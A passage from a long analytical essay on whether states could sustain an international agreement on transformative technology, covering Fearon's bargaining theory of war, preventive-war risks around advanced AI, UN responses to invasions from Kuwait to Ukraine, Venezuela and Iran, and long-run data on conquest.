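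- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 0.76 times the value of winning safely, each state races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused.
- If it would cost between about 0.76 and 2.2 times that value, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If it would cost more than that, each state pauses even if the other races.

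The exact thresholds matter little because they depend on invented payoffs. The useful result is that the same two states can face a different game if their estimate of the danger changes. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more states. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. According to Roussel and colleagues, a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* combines the two views.

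In Bostrom's worst case, one state's failure could devastate the world, so a state that defected would destroy the benefit it hoped to gain by free-riding. Each state therefore has a reason to hold back if it is confident that all the others will, but it is hard to be that confident about many states. If 193 states each had a 99 percent chance of keeping the rule, and their chances were independent, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 14 percent. For five states it would be 95 percent. A government that fears the disaster less than the others do could also demand major concessions in return for its cooperation. If the technology would ruin only the defector's rivals, and not the defector too, defecting could be very attractive.

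Free-riding also becomes less attractive if members can deny outsiders something valuable. Suppose four countries in the five-country example cooperate and cut the fifth off from a product worth 1.5 to it. The fifth now gets 10.5 by staying out and 11 by joining, so it joins. Any loss greater than 1 would be enough, because without the cutoff the fifth would gain only 1 by staying out. That is small compared with the 11 that each country gains from full cooperation.

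Barrett credits this kind of threat, in his case trade restrictions, with deterring free-riding under the Montreal Protocol. *Earth stewardship* describes a similar proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate club, whose members would give trade benefits only to one another. The threat still has to be credible. Withholding a product costs its sellers money, and it achieves little if the target can buy the product elsewhere. The League's members faced this problem with oil in 1936, because the United States was not a member.

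## Why states fight when a deal would cost less

Cutting a state off from a product is a milder threat than war, yet even the threat of war often fails to produce a deal. According to the argument from war, this suggests that states would not cooperate over technology either. Whether that follows depends on why states fight, and the most influential explanation among political scientists is in Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995).

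Fearon begins with the puzzle of why states fight at all. War kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. A government may have expected to gain more than it lost, but that does not explain the war, because it would have gained even more by getting the same terms in peace. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it", but the lack of a world government is not enough to explain why states fight when they are also free to settle.

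### The range of acceptable deals

Suppose that states A and B both want a territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The war costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b. A therefore expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Both prefer peace if A's share of the territory lies between:

p − a and p + b

If p is 0.6 and the war would cost each side 0.1, A expects 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war, and a split of 0.6 to 0.4 leaves each 0.1 better off. The range is always a + b wide, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

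A deal that avoids war need not be fair. Each state's share depends on how well it would do in a war, so a strong state can win large concessions from a weak one without fighting. Two such neighbours may stay at peace for years only because the weaker one keeps giving way.

Fearon's result requires three assumptions. The two sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is. They don't enjoy gambling with their own survival, which seems true of most leaders, though he suggests Hitler as a possible exception. They are also able to divide the stakes.

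He gives little weight to the possibility that the stakes cannot be divided. Two princes cannot share a throne, and a quarrel over who would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War. But most disputes involve several issues, and governments can trade one against another or pay, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia. They could even draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done to share out construction contracts. Governments that refuse such compromises usually do so because of domestic politics, not the nature of the stakes.

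Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible stakes are one more case of a promise that nobody can enforce. If one side has a 0.6 chance of winning the throne in a war, a lottery with the same odds would give both sides the same chances without the damage of a war. Both sides would therefore do better with the lottery, even though nobody can divide the throne, but the loser could still start a war.

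### Secrets and bluffing

One of Fearon's two main causes of war is private information combined with a motive to bluff. Suppose A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. If war costs each side 0.1, A will not accept less than 0.7 and B will not concede more than 0.6, so they cannot agree. A and B could in principle compare what they know and arrive at a shared estimate, but Fearon argues that the motive to bluff can keep them from doing so.

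The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is one of his examples. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Japan could have tried to explain this to the Russians, but they had no reason to believe it, and telling them how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

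States can also agree on each side's chance of winning and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose A's chance of winning, p, is 0.6 and its cost of war is 0.1. B's cost might be 0.05 or 0.3, and A thinks the two equally likely. A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.9, which B will accept only if its cost is 0.3. If B fights, A expects 0.5, so the bigger demand is worth 0.7 to A on average. That is more than the 0.65 A could get without a fight, so A does better making the bigger demand despite a 50 percent risk of war.

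B cannot prevent this by announcing that it would fight, because it would say the same thing if it were bluffing. In July 1914 Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings changed little. To be believed, a government has to do something a bluffer would hesitate to do, such as mobilising its army, which can itself make war more likely.

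### Promises that states cannot make credible

Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power or incentives change. This can happen even when the two sides know everything about each other. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and with no sheriff in town, neither can trust the other's promise not to.

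A large advantage from striking first puts states in the same position. Suppose A has a 0.75 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.45 chance if B does, and war costs each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65 of that value, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.55, so no peaceful split satisfies both. The threat of later punishment doesn't deter an attack if the first strike destroys the victim. But Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars on its own. Even the governments of 1914, which thought that attacking first was a great advantage, had lived in peace for years with the same weapons.

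Concessions can also create a commitment problem if they strengthen the state that receives them. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some small islands from Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused largely because it expected him to use the islands to demand more. Both countries suffered heavy losses in the war that followed. The early uranium survey in the Baruch Plan posed a similar problem for the Soviet Union.

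### When a new technology shifts power

The commitment problem most relevant to transformative technology arises when one state is about to become much stronger. It can lead to preventive war.

Suppose A and B share an income of 1 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner keeps all the income from then on, and the war costs each side a total of 1. A would win a war today with probability 0.4. Within a year it will have a new technology that raises this to 0.9. B reasons as follows:

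1. If it attacks now, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.
2. If it waits, the most A can pay it in the first year is the whole of that year's income, which is 1.
3. After that, A could expect 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 from fighting over the remaining income of 9, so A will not settle for less. This leaves B with at most 1.9.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.9 to B, and it attacks.

Both would prefer a deal that gave B 0.6 every year, since B would get 6 in total and A would get 4, compared with 5 and 3 from war. But after the first year, A would receive only 3.6 by keeping the deal and at least 7.1 by breaking it. A would be willing to give B the missing 2.1 in advance, but it can offer at most 1 in the first year.

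Under Powell's general condition, peace breaks down if what the rising state can secure by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, what A can secure by fighting rises from 3 to 7.1, a shift of 4.1, while peace saves only 2. If A's chance of winning rose by 0.1 a year for five years instead, A could keep B from attacking with payments along the way, so the danger depends on the speed of the change as well as its size.

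Fearon stresses that B, the declining state, attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to invade later. German leaders in 1914 worried that a more powerful Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised not to, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war on its own, since German leaders hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them much more willing to risk war.

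The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who thinks preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves. These views are compatible if shifting power mostly makes other quarrels more dangerous.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) objects that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem, since two states that survive a war still cannot make binding promises. The example above avoids this difficulty by assuming that the winner keeps everything forever, but few real wars end that way.

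The rising state can sometimes solve the problem itself by limiting or sharing its new strength. In the example, if A could give up the technology in a way B could check, and they kept to the split of 0.6 to 0.4, A would get 4 instead of the 3 it expects from being attacked. European powers occasionally did something similar when they let rivals gain territory to balance their own gains. So even the leading state may have a selfish reason to accept limits on a technology if it believes its rivals would otherwise attack.

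### An experiment on the two causes

These causes are hard to separate in the historical record because leaders usually face both at once. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek, 2015) used laboratory experiments to isolate the effect of each on the risk of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased the number of conflicts. When power was due to shift, adding private information made no significant difference. Quek also studied Japan's 1941 decision to go to war with the United States and found that it supported the experimental results.

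This is useful evidence because the players fought more often when a power shift was coming, even though they had no history of hatred and no generals or voters to please. But it does not show that secrecy is harmless, since the comparison covers only bargaining in which power was about to shift. People in a laboratory also have far less to lose than governments, so the results are a poor guide to how often real states would choose war.

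### Leaders who do not pay, and leaders who misjudge

Fearon models each state as a single rational actor. He acknowledges that this leaves out important causes of war, including leaders who benefit from the fighting while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm.

A deal can still be possible with such a leader. If A's leader bears none of the cost in the original example, A will insist on at least 0.6 instead of 0.5, but B will still concede up to 0.7. A deal becomes impossible only if the leader gains something from the war itself. If fighting would strengthen the leader's hold on power, and the leader values that at 0.15, A will demand at least 0.75, more than B will concede. Ideology can have the same effect when a government believes that compromise is shameful or that its neighbour has no right to exist.

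Misjudgement can also lead to war. Leaders may believe their own propaganda about the courage of their soldiers, and experts with the same information may disagree about how new weapons will perform. Fearon offers some evidence that such misjudgement is common. Rational leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's tough stand that the opponent is stronger than they thought, but he did not know of any clear case of this during a crisis.

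These causes limit what any agreement can do. Better inspections can correct a mistaken estimate of a rival's strength, but they help little if a leader ignores the findings or needs a conflict to stay in office.

### Testing the argument from war

According to the argument from war, states that break the rule against invasion would also break a rule on technology. The theory suggests that this depends on why they invaded. Some wars look like a failure by both sides to find a deal they could trust, while others look much more like one government's decision to take what it wanted.

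| Why the deal failed | Example | What it implies for a technology agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One side hid its strength and could not prove it safely | Russia and Japan, 1904 | Inspections would help, but states have reasons to resist them |
| One side feared its rival's growing power | Germany and Russia, 1914 | The agreement must prevent the shift or make it gradual |
| A concession would have strengthened the other side | Finland and the Soviet Union, 1939 | Early steps must not give one party a lasting advantage |
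| One side wanted more than its victim could accept | Italy and Ethiopia, 1935 | Others must be willing to make refusal costly |

The categories overlap, and scholars often disagree about where a war belongs. Finland refused a deal it could not trust, but the Soviet Union chose to make the demand and then to invade. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is hard to classify for the same reason. An invasion is not a coordination failure just because the victim could have surrendered first. Mussolini wanted Ethiopia, and the League's members gave him little reason to think they would stop him.

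If most wars were of this last kind, the argument from war would be fairly strong. A government that conquers a neighbour because nobody will stop it has little reason to respect a technology rule that nobody enforces. But wars that begin in distrust show that states can want a peaceful deal and still fail to get one. A technology agreement could include inspections, gradual steps and other provisions that make promises easier to trust.

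An agreement on transformative technology would directly affect states' future power, so the commitment problem is likely to be worse than in a dispute over money or most pieces of land. The argument from war may therefore be roughly right that states would reject a global decision process, but for the wrong reason. They might reject it because they cannot rely on one another's promises, even if they would all prefer to live under it.

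Refusing a treaty is much easier than invading a country, which requires raising an army, finding a victim weak enough to beat and risking defeat. A state can decline to sign and still benefit when others comply. Many states that would never start a war might therefore refuse a technology rule, so the record of invasions is a poor guide to how many holdouts to expect.

It would also be a mistake to assume that a state willing to invade another will refuse to join a treaty. The Soviet Union invaded Finland but later joined the biological weapons ban, which it then broke in secret.

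Disagreement about AI could also narrow the range of deals that states would accept. When two states dispute a province, they know what they are dividing, and each can judge from the two armies roughly what it could win by force. In a negotiation over AI, they might disagree about whether the technology will be decisive at all. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will see little reason to make concessions, however credible the other side's promises are.

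### Whether advanced AI could start a war

Several researchers have applied the theory of preventive war to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs, and that some leaders might act to prevent this. Katzke and Futerman also think states would have rational grounds to see a rival's project as a threat to their existence, which could justify military intervention. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, add that a state might be tempted to fight to gain the advantages of advanced AI for itself as well as to deny them to a rival.

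The nuclear precedents in *Superintelligence Strategy* are weaker than they first appear. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, even though the United States was much stronger than either target. The precedents show that people take preventive war seriously when a rival is close to a powerful weapon, but also that governments have decided against it.

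*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons for doubt. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to fight over it. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, so an attack on data centres could be catastrophic for the attacker.

In the earlier example, B would attack only if it thought the new technology had more than about a 53 percent chance of working. And if each side would lose more than about 2 in a war, the losses avoided by keeping the peace would outweigh even the jump from 0.4 to 0.9. The losses in a nuclear war would almost certainly be larger than that.

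The paper still does not rule out war. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, whose status is disputed, also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The former US official Jacob Stokes has publicly listed missile and bomb attacks as a last option if China developed human-level AI first, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

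Some critics think threatening such attacks would make matters worse. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither side could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. Two nuclear powers would therefore be threatening war over conditions neither could define. This is a strong objection to relying on the threat, though a frightened government could still attack on poor information.

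A state that leads in AI could instead try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage against its adversaries. If the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain and exploit such an advantage, a believable promise would be difficult and might need technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, even partial reassurance could keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. In the example, B would refrain from attacking if it thought the chance of A gaining the technology and exploiting it was below about 53 percent.

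Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a different approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, based on how the superpowers made their nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that it could deter a conflict without slowing its own progress. An attack would then achieve less, which could make it less attractive. But resilience would do little to reassure a rival that fears American progress itself, and that rival might still ask for a limit on the technology.

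## Invasions since 1990 and the long record of conquest

Iraq held Kuwait for less than seven months in 1990 and 1991, while Russia has held Crimea since 2014. Both invaders had accepted the UN Charter's rule against force. The outcomes differed because of what other states were able and willing to do about each invasion.

### Kuwait, 1990–1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait, a small oil producer to which it owed billions of dollars, on 2 August 1990. The Security Council demanded the same day that Iraq withdraw, by 14 votes to none, with Yemen not voting. It then raised the pressure in stages:

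1. On 6 August it banned almost all trade with Iraq, including trade in oil.
2. On 9 August all fifteen members declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void.
3. On 25 August it allowed navies to stop ships that were breaking the embargo.
4. On 29 November, in resolution 678, it authorised states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

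Iraq stayed in Kuwait, so a US-led coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. Its ground attack began on 24 February and drove the Iraqi army out in about four days.

This was possible partly because no permanent member wanted to protect Iraq. The Soviet Union had armed it for years, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted good relations with the West. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, notes that Moscow cast no veto between March 1984 and April 1994.

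The United States also had a strong reason to fight, because an Iraqi army in Kuwait threatened Saudi Arabia's oilfields. The United States sent about half a million troops, and Saudi Arabia gave them bases. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the United States.

The embargo on Iraq was much tighter than the one on Italy in 1935. Iraq depended on oil exports, which left through the Gulf or through pipelines across Turkey and Saudi Arabia, and both governments cooperated with the embargo. Even so, more than five months of sanctions did not get Iraq out of Kuwait.

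As in Korea, the Council authorised force but ordered nobody to fight. The American and British governments thought they already had the right to help Kuwait defend itself, so they might have gone to war without resolution 678. The Council's approval still made it easier to recruit allies and win over a doubtful US Senate, which approved the war by 52 votes to 47. Kuwait is good evidence that states can reverse a conquest when the strongest of them wants to, but we can learn little from it about whether a powerful state would obey the Council.

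### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

Ukraine came out of the Soviet Union with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, as Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* recounts, though Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return it received the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession* (1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum, which took effect on 5 December 1994. Russia, Britain and the United States made six commitments:

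1. to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders
2. not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the Charter
3. not to use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their own interests
4. to seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it faced aggression, or a threat of it, involving nuclear weapons
5. not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state
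6. to consult if questions arose about these commitments

None of the commitments required anyone to defend Ukraine against a conventional invasion, and Russia could have vetoed any help under the fourth. According to Euromaidan Press (2014), Ukraine had asked for guarantees that amounted to an alliance, but none of the other three signatories was prepared to give them. The wording hid some of this disagreement. The Macdonald-Laurier Institute points out that the English text says "assurances" while the Ukrainian text, which is equally valid, says "guarantees".

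It is far from clear that Ukraine could have kept the weapons, though some people conclude that it should have. It would first have had to gain control of them while it was short of money and both Washington and Moscow were pressing it to disarm.

### Ukraine, 2014–2022

In late February 2014, after protests had driven Ukraine's president from office, Russian soldiers without insignia took over Crimea with very little fighting. Russia annexed it on 18 March. President Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution might have created a new state, to which Russia had made no promises. Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution declaring Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid. The General Assembly then declared it invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, but Russia kept Crimea. Western governments imposed fairly limited sanctions, while Russia backed an armed uprising in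 the eastern region of Donbas.

Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day eleven Security Council members supported a draft resolution deploring it, China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure. Russia could not veto the referral because it was procedural. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes this as the first such referral in forty years. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

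Ukraine also went to the International Court of Justice. It needed a treaty that gave the court jurisdiction over Russia, and chose the Genocide Convention because Russia had justified the invasion by accusing Ukraine of genocide. On 16 March the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately. Russia ignored the order and could have vetoed any attempt by the Council to enforce it. In 2024 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the claim that the invasion itself broke the Convention.

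Within three weeks of the invasion, a large majority of governments and the UN's highest court had both found against Russia, but neither could make it stop.

Sanctions were the main form of pressure left to governments unwilling to fight a nuclear power. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and a few dozen others froze roughly 300 billion dollars of Russia's central bank reserves and restricted exports of advanced technology. Even Switzerland, which the League had excused from sanctions in 1938, adopted the European measures. But China, India, Brazil, Turkey, the Gulf monarchies and most of Africa and Latin America did not join. India, which had bought very little Russian oil before the war, was soon getting about a third of its crude from Russia at a discount.

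The sanctioning states partly planned for this. From December 2022 they let Western ships and insurers handle Russian oil sold to other countries only if the price was at or below a cap, initially 60 dollars a barrel. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's income without requiring India or China to join. It only partly worked, because Russia assembled its own fleet of old tankers. It is still an unusually practical answer to holdouts, because it relied on services the participants controlled.

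Many governments that voted against the invasion would not make sacrifices to oppose it. Voting in the Assembly requires little of a government, so the 141 votes are a poor guide to how many states would help enforce a rule. Support had also shrunk by February 2025, when only 93 states voted for an Assembly resolution blaming Russia for the invasion, and the United States, under President Donald Trump, voted against it. On the same day, the Security Council adopted a short American text that called for an end to the war without assigning blame. According to Security Council Report, Russia vetoed two amendments to that text.

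### The war in December 2026

The war in Ukraine is now nearly five years old. *UCDP* (2026), from Uppsala University's conflict data programme, records at least 94,700 battle deaths in it during 2025, about 62 percent of the world total. Russia controls around a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea. Its spring 2026 offensive failed and Ukraine has retaken some ground, but no deal is imminent, according to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*.

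Report.az's *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas* (2026) reports that negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and that Ukraine hopes for another round before Christmas. Citing the Financial Times, Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* says that American officials want a deal by early January, before the Democrats take control of Congress, though Trump denies setting a deadline. Russia is demanding all of Donbas and a withdrawal of NATO forces to their 1997 lines.

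At the start of December, American, European and Ukrainian officials met to agree on a common position, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026). France and the three Baltic states have since called for an immediate ceasefire. The Kremlin had already said it wanted peace, not a temporary truce, according to RBC's *Франция, Эстония, Латвия и Литва призвали Россию к немедленному прекращению огня* (2026).

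The talks face the commitment problem. Ukraine fears that Russia would use a ceasefire to rebuild its army and attack again, so President Volodymyr Zelensky insists on credible security guarantees, as Soha's *Nga* reports. After the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine has good reason to want more than another written assurance. NATO membership is the guarantee most likely to make a deal safe for Ukraine, but Russia says it cannot accept this and calls Ukraine's ambition to join a root cause of the war. Giving up the rest of Donbas would also deprive Ukraine of fortified positions it would need if Russia attacked again, much as gaining Finland's islands in 1939 might have helped the Soviet Union demand more.

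### Force by other permanent members in 2025 and 2026

The United States, a permanent member like Russia, also used force in these years. In September 2025 it began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs from Venezuela. It had carried out four deadly strikes by the time the Council met in emergency session in October, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). Later that month Russia circulated a mild statement that urged restraint without naming the United States, but withdrew it after the United States objected to any statement.

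On 3 January 2026 American forces entered Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and flew them out of the country. Euronews (2026) quotes the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, calling this a "surgical law enforcement operation". France told the UN Security Council that the operation violated the principle against using force. Most European and African members avoided saying so directly.

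The Security Council held three open briefings on Venezuela between October and January and adopted nothing. A month after the operation, Security Council Report found that nobody had proposed a text in the Council or the General Assembly. Governments had done more in similar earlier cases. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, it vetoed a Council resolution criticizing the invasion, and the Assembly then passed a similar one by 108 votes to 9. After the United States invaded Panama in 1989, it vetoed another with Britain and France, and the Assembly condemned the invasion by 75 to 20. In 2026, some European governments apparently feared that Ukraine would lose American support if they criticized the United States. A state that others depend on can therefore avoid even a symbolic defeat.

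The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against countries across the region. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) counts one resolution on the war up to that point. It condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan and passed by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States*. The Council adopted nothing about the attack that started the war. A Russian draft on the fighting got four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without what Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war* calls an American veto.

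The war also closed most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Gulf states asked the Council to authorise "all necessary means" to reopen it, the phrase the Council had used for Kuwait. Russia, China and France objected, according to Newsmax's *Russia, China Veto UN Hormuz Resolution* (2026), and the sponsors weakened the text until it only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts. On 7 April eleven members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. They argued that governments could still read it as permission to use force, and that it ignored how the war began. In May, 138 governments co-sponsored a draft on clearing mines from the strait, but its sponsors never put it to a vote because they expected another veto.

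The United States may invade Cuba next. Cuba's foreign minister told the Council in May that an American oil blockade was an act of war (Aydogan, 2026, *US oil, energy blockade 'is an act of war,' Cuba warns*). American planners have studied an air assault on the island, but nobody has authorised one, according to Asianet Newsable's *Is Trump Planning Military Operation in Cuba?*.

Counting vetoes would miss most of this. In the first half of 2026, a veto blocked only one draft, but the Council held no votes on Ukraine in those months, and a government that expects a veto often doesn't write a draft.

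### What the data on conquest count

Judging whether invasion has become more or less common over the long run requires evidence from more than recent wars. *The Internationalists* (2017), by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, counts conquests before and after the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928. *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), by the political scientist Mark Zacher, examines the outcomes of wars over territory. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020) collects attempts at conquest that earlier counts missed. Uppsala University counts all kinds of armed conflict involving a state, including civil wars.

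| Source | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hathaway and Shapiro | Territory that one state took from another by force, from 1816 | About one conquest every ten months before 1928 and one every four years after 1948 |
| Zacher | Wars over territory from 1648 to 2000, and whether they moved borders | Roughly four in five moved borders before 1945, and 30 percent did afterwards |
| Altman | Attempts to seize territory from 1918 to 2018, including small and failed ones | Attempts on whole states became rare, but small seizures remained common |
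| Uppsala University | Conflicts since 1946 that involve a state and kill at least 25 people in battle in a year | 65 in 2025, eight of them between states, both records |

Hathaway and Shapiro estimate that the average state's chance of losing territory to conquest was 1.33 percent a year before 1928 and 0.17 percent a year after 1948. If those chances were constant, a state would have about a 63 percent chance of losing territory at least once in 75 years at the old rate, and about a 12 percent chance at the new one. The amount of land conquered fell even more, from about 295,000 square kilometres a year to about 15,000.

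Russia has taken a fifth of Ukraine, about 120,000 square kilometres. All conquerors together took that much land every eight years on average after 1948, compared with every five months before 1928.

By contrast, Uppsala's figures show that conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most since the data begin in 1946. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts in 2025 killed at least 1,000 people in battle, which is the programme's definition of a war. That was the most wars since 1992.

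These figures are consistent with the decline in conquest, because states can fight without trying to take territory. The eight conflicts include the fighting between Iran and Israel, which do not share a border. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, also lists border clashes between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Conversely, a government can seize land while killing very few people, as Russia did in Crimea, so such a seizure may fall below Uppsala's threshold.

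There are more than 300 land borders between countries, and at least five of the conflicts in 2025 were between neighbours. Even in that record year, armies fought across only about one border in sixty. This does not prove that the rule restrained the other countries, because many neighbours have no reason to fight.

Altman's work is the most serious challenge to the optimistic account. He finds that states adapted to the risk of war. Before 1945, an aggressor often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas. Since then, aggressors have more often seized a small, thinly populated or undefended place and hoped that the owner would not fight for it. Argentina tried this in the Falkland Islands in 1982 and misjudged Britain's response. Altman concludes that governments avoid aggression likely to start a war more than they avoid taking territory itself. If states treated a technology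 rule the same way, they would commit many small breaches of a compute threshold, each too minor to seem worth a confrontation.

Strong states can also get much of what they want without taking land. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that since 1945 conquerors had almost stopped abolishing whole states, and powerful governments had turned to replacing foreign leaders instead. In Venezuela, for example, the United States removed a president but annexed nothing, so a count of conquests would leave this case out.

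### Why conquest became rarer

Hathaway and Shapiro give the 1928 Pact much of the credit for the decline in conquest. Before it, a conqueror gained legal title to what it took. Afterwards other states increasingly refused to recognise conquests, which made captured land harder to sell, borrow against or keep. But Japan and Italy still took large territories in the 1930s, and Britain eventually recognised Italy's conquests. Most of the land seized between 1928 and 1948 did go back to its former owners, as Hathaway and Shapiro point out, but it took a world war to return it, and the victors' armies probably mattered at least as much as the legal change.

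Nuclear weapons are a common alternative explanation. They probably helped keep the great powers from fighting one another directly, but they explain less well why states without nuclear weapons or nuclear allies also stopped losing territory to their neighbours. They can also protect an aggressor. A coalition attacked Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, but no government has sent an army to Ukraine to expel Russia, which has thousands.

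Another explanation is that conquest is less profitable than it used to be. A modern economy depends heavily on skills, firms and trade, which are harder to capture than farmland, and an invader may lose its customers. But heavy trade between Germany and Britain did not prevent war in 1914, and some wealth can still be seized, such as the oil of Kuwait, which Iraq invaded in 1990. Resistance by occupied populations has probably also made conquest more expensive.

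American power may also have done a great deal to reduce conquest. US alliances covered western Europe, Japan and South Korea, and the United States supplied most of the force that freed Kuwait. If American power was the main cause, the decline depends on American policy continuing. Security Council Report notes that Trump has promised to annex Greenland and take back the Panama Canal. He has not done either, but such threats are a bad sign for the rule against conquest because they come from the state that did most to enforce it.

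Nobody can fully separate these causes, because most of them began around 1945. Zacher thought several contributed, including a fear that territorial aggression would lead to another major war. The rule and the consequences of breaking it also reinforce each other. For example, sanctions against an invader are easier to organise when governments already agree that invasion is illegal.

### A failure or a partial success

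The ban on conquest seems to have been a partial success, at least until the last decade, because states have conquered far less often since 1945. It looks like a failure if judged by what happens when a great power breaks it. The war has badly hurt Russia, but Russia still holds the land it took, and the Council has adopted nothing against the United States over Venezuela or Iran. None of the three studies of conquest covers the years after 2018, so it is too early to say whether Ukraine is an exception or the start of a reversal.

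The second premise of the argument from war is therefore true but much weaker than it sounds. States do break the rule against invasion, but most of them keep it in most years. If they keep it mainly because of nuclear deterrence and the falling value of land, those reasons will not apply to a technology agreement, which will need penalties of its own.

Since 1948, there has been one conquest every four years. If the technology were as dangerous as the one in Bostrom's worst case, the world could not withstand breaches at that rate, even with such penalties.

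## Enforcing weapons bans on Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq, North Korea and Iran all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments later tried to stop each of them from building nuclear weapons. They used inspections, trade bans, bombing and, in Iraq, an invasion. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, while Iraq did not and Iran apparently has not, though inspectors no longer know where Iran's enriched uranium is.

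### Osirak, 1981

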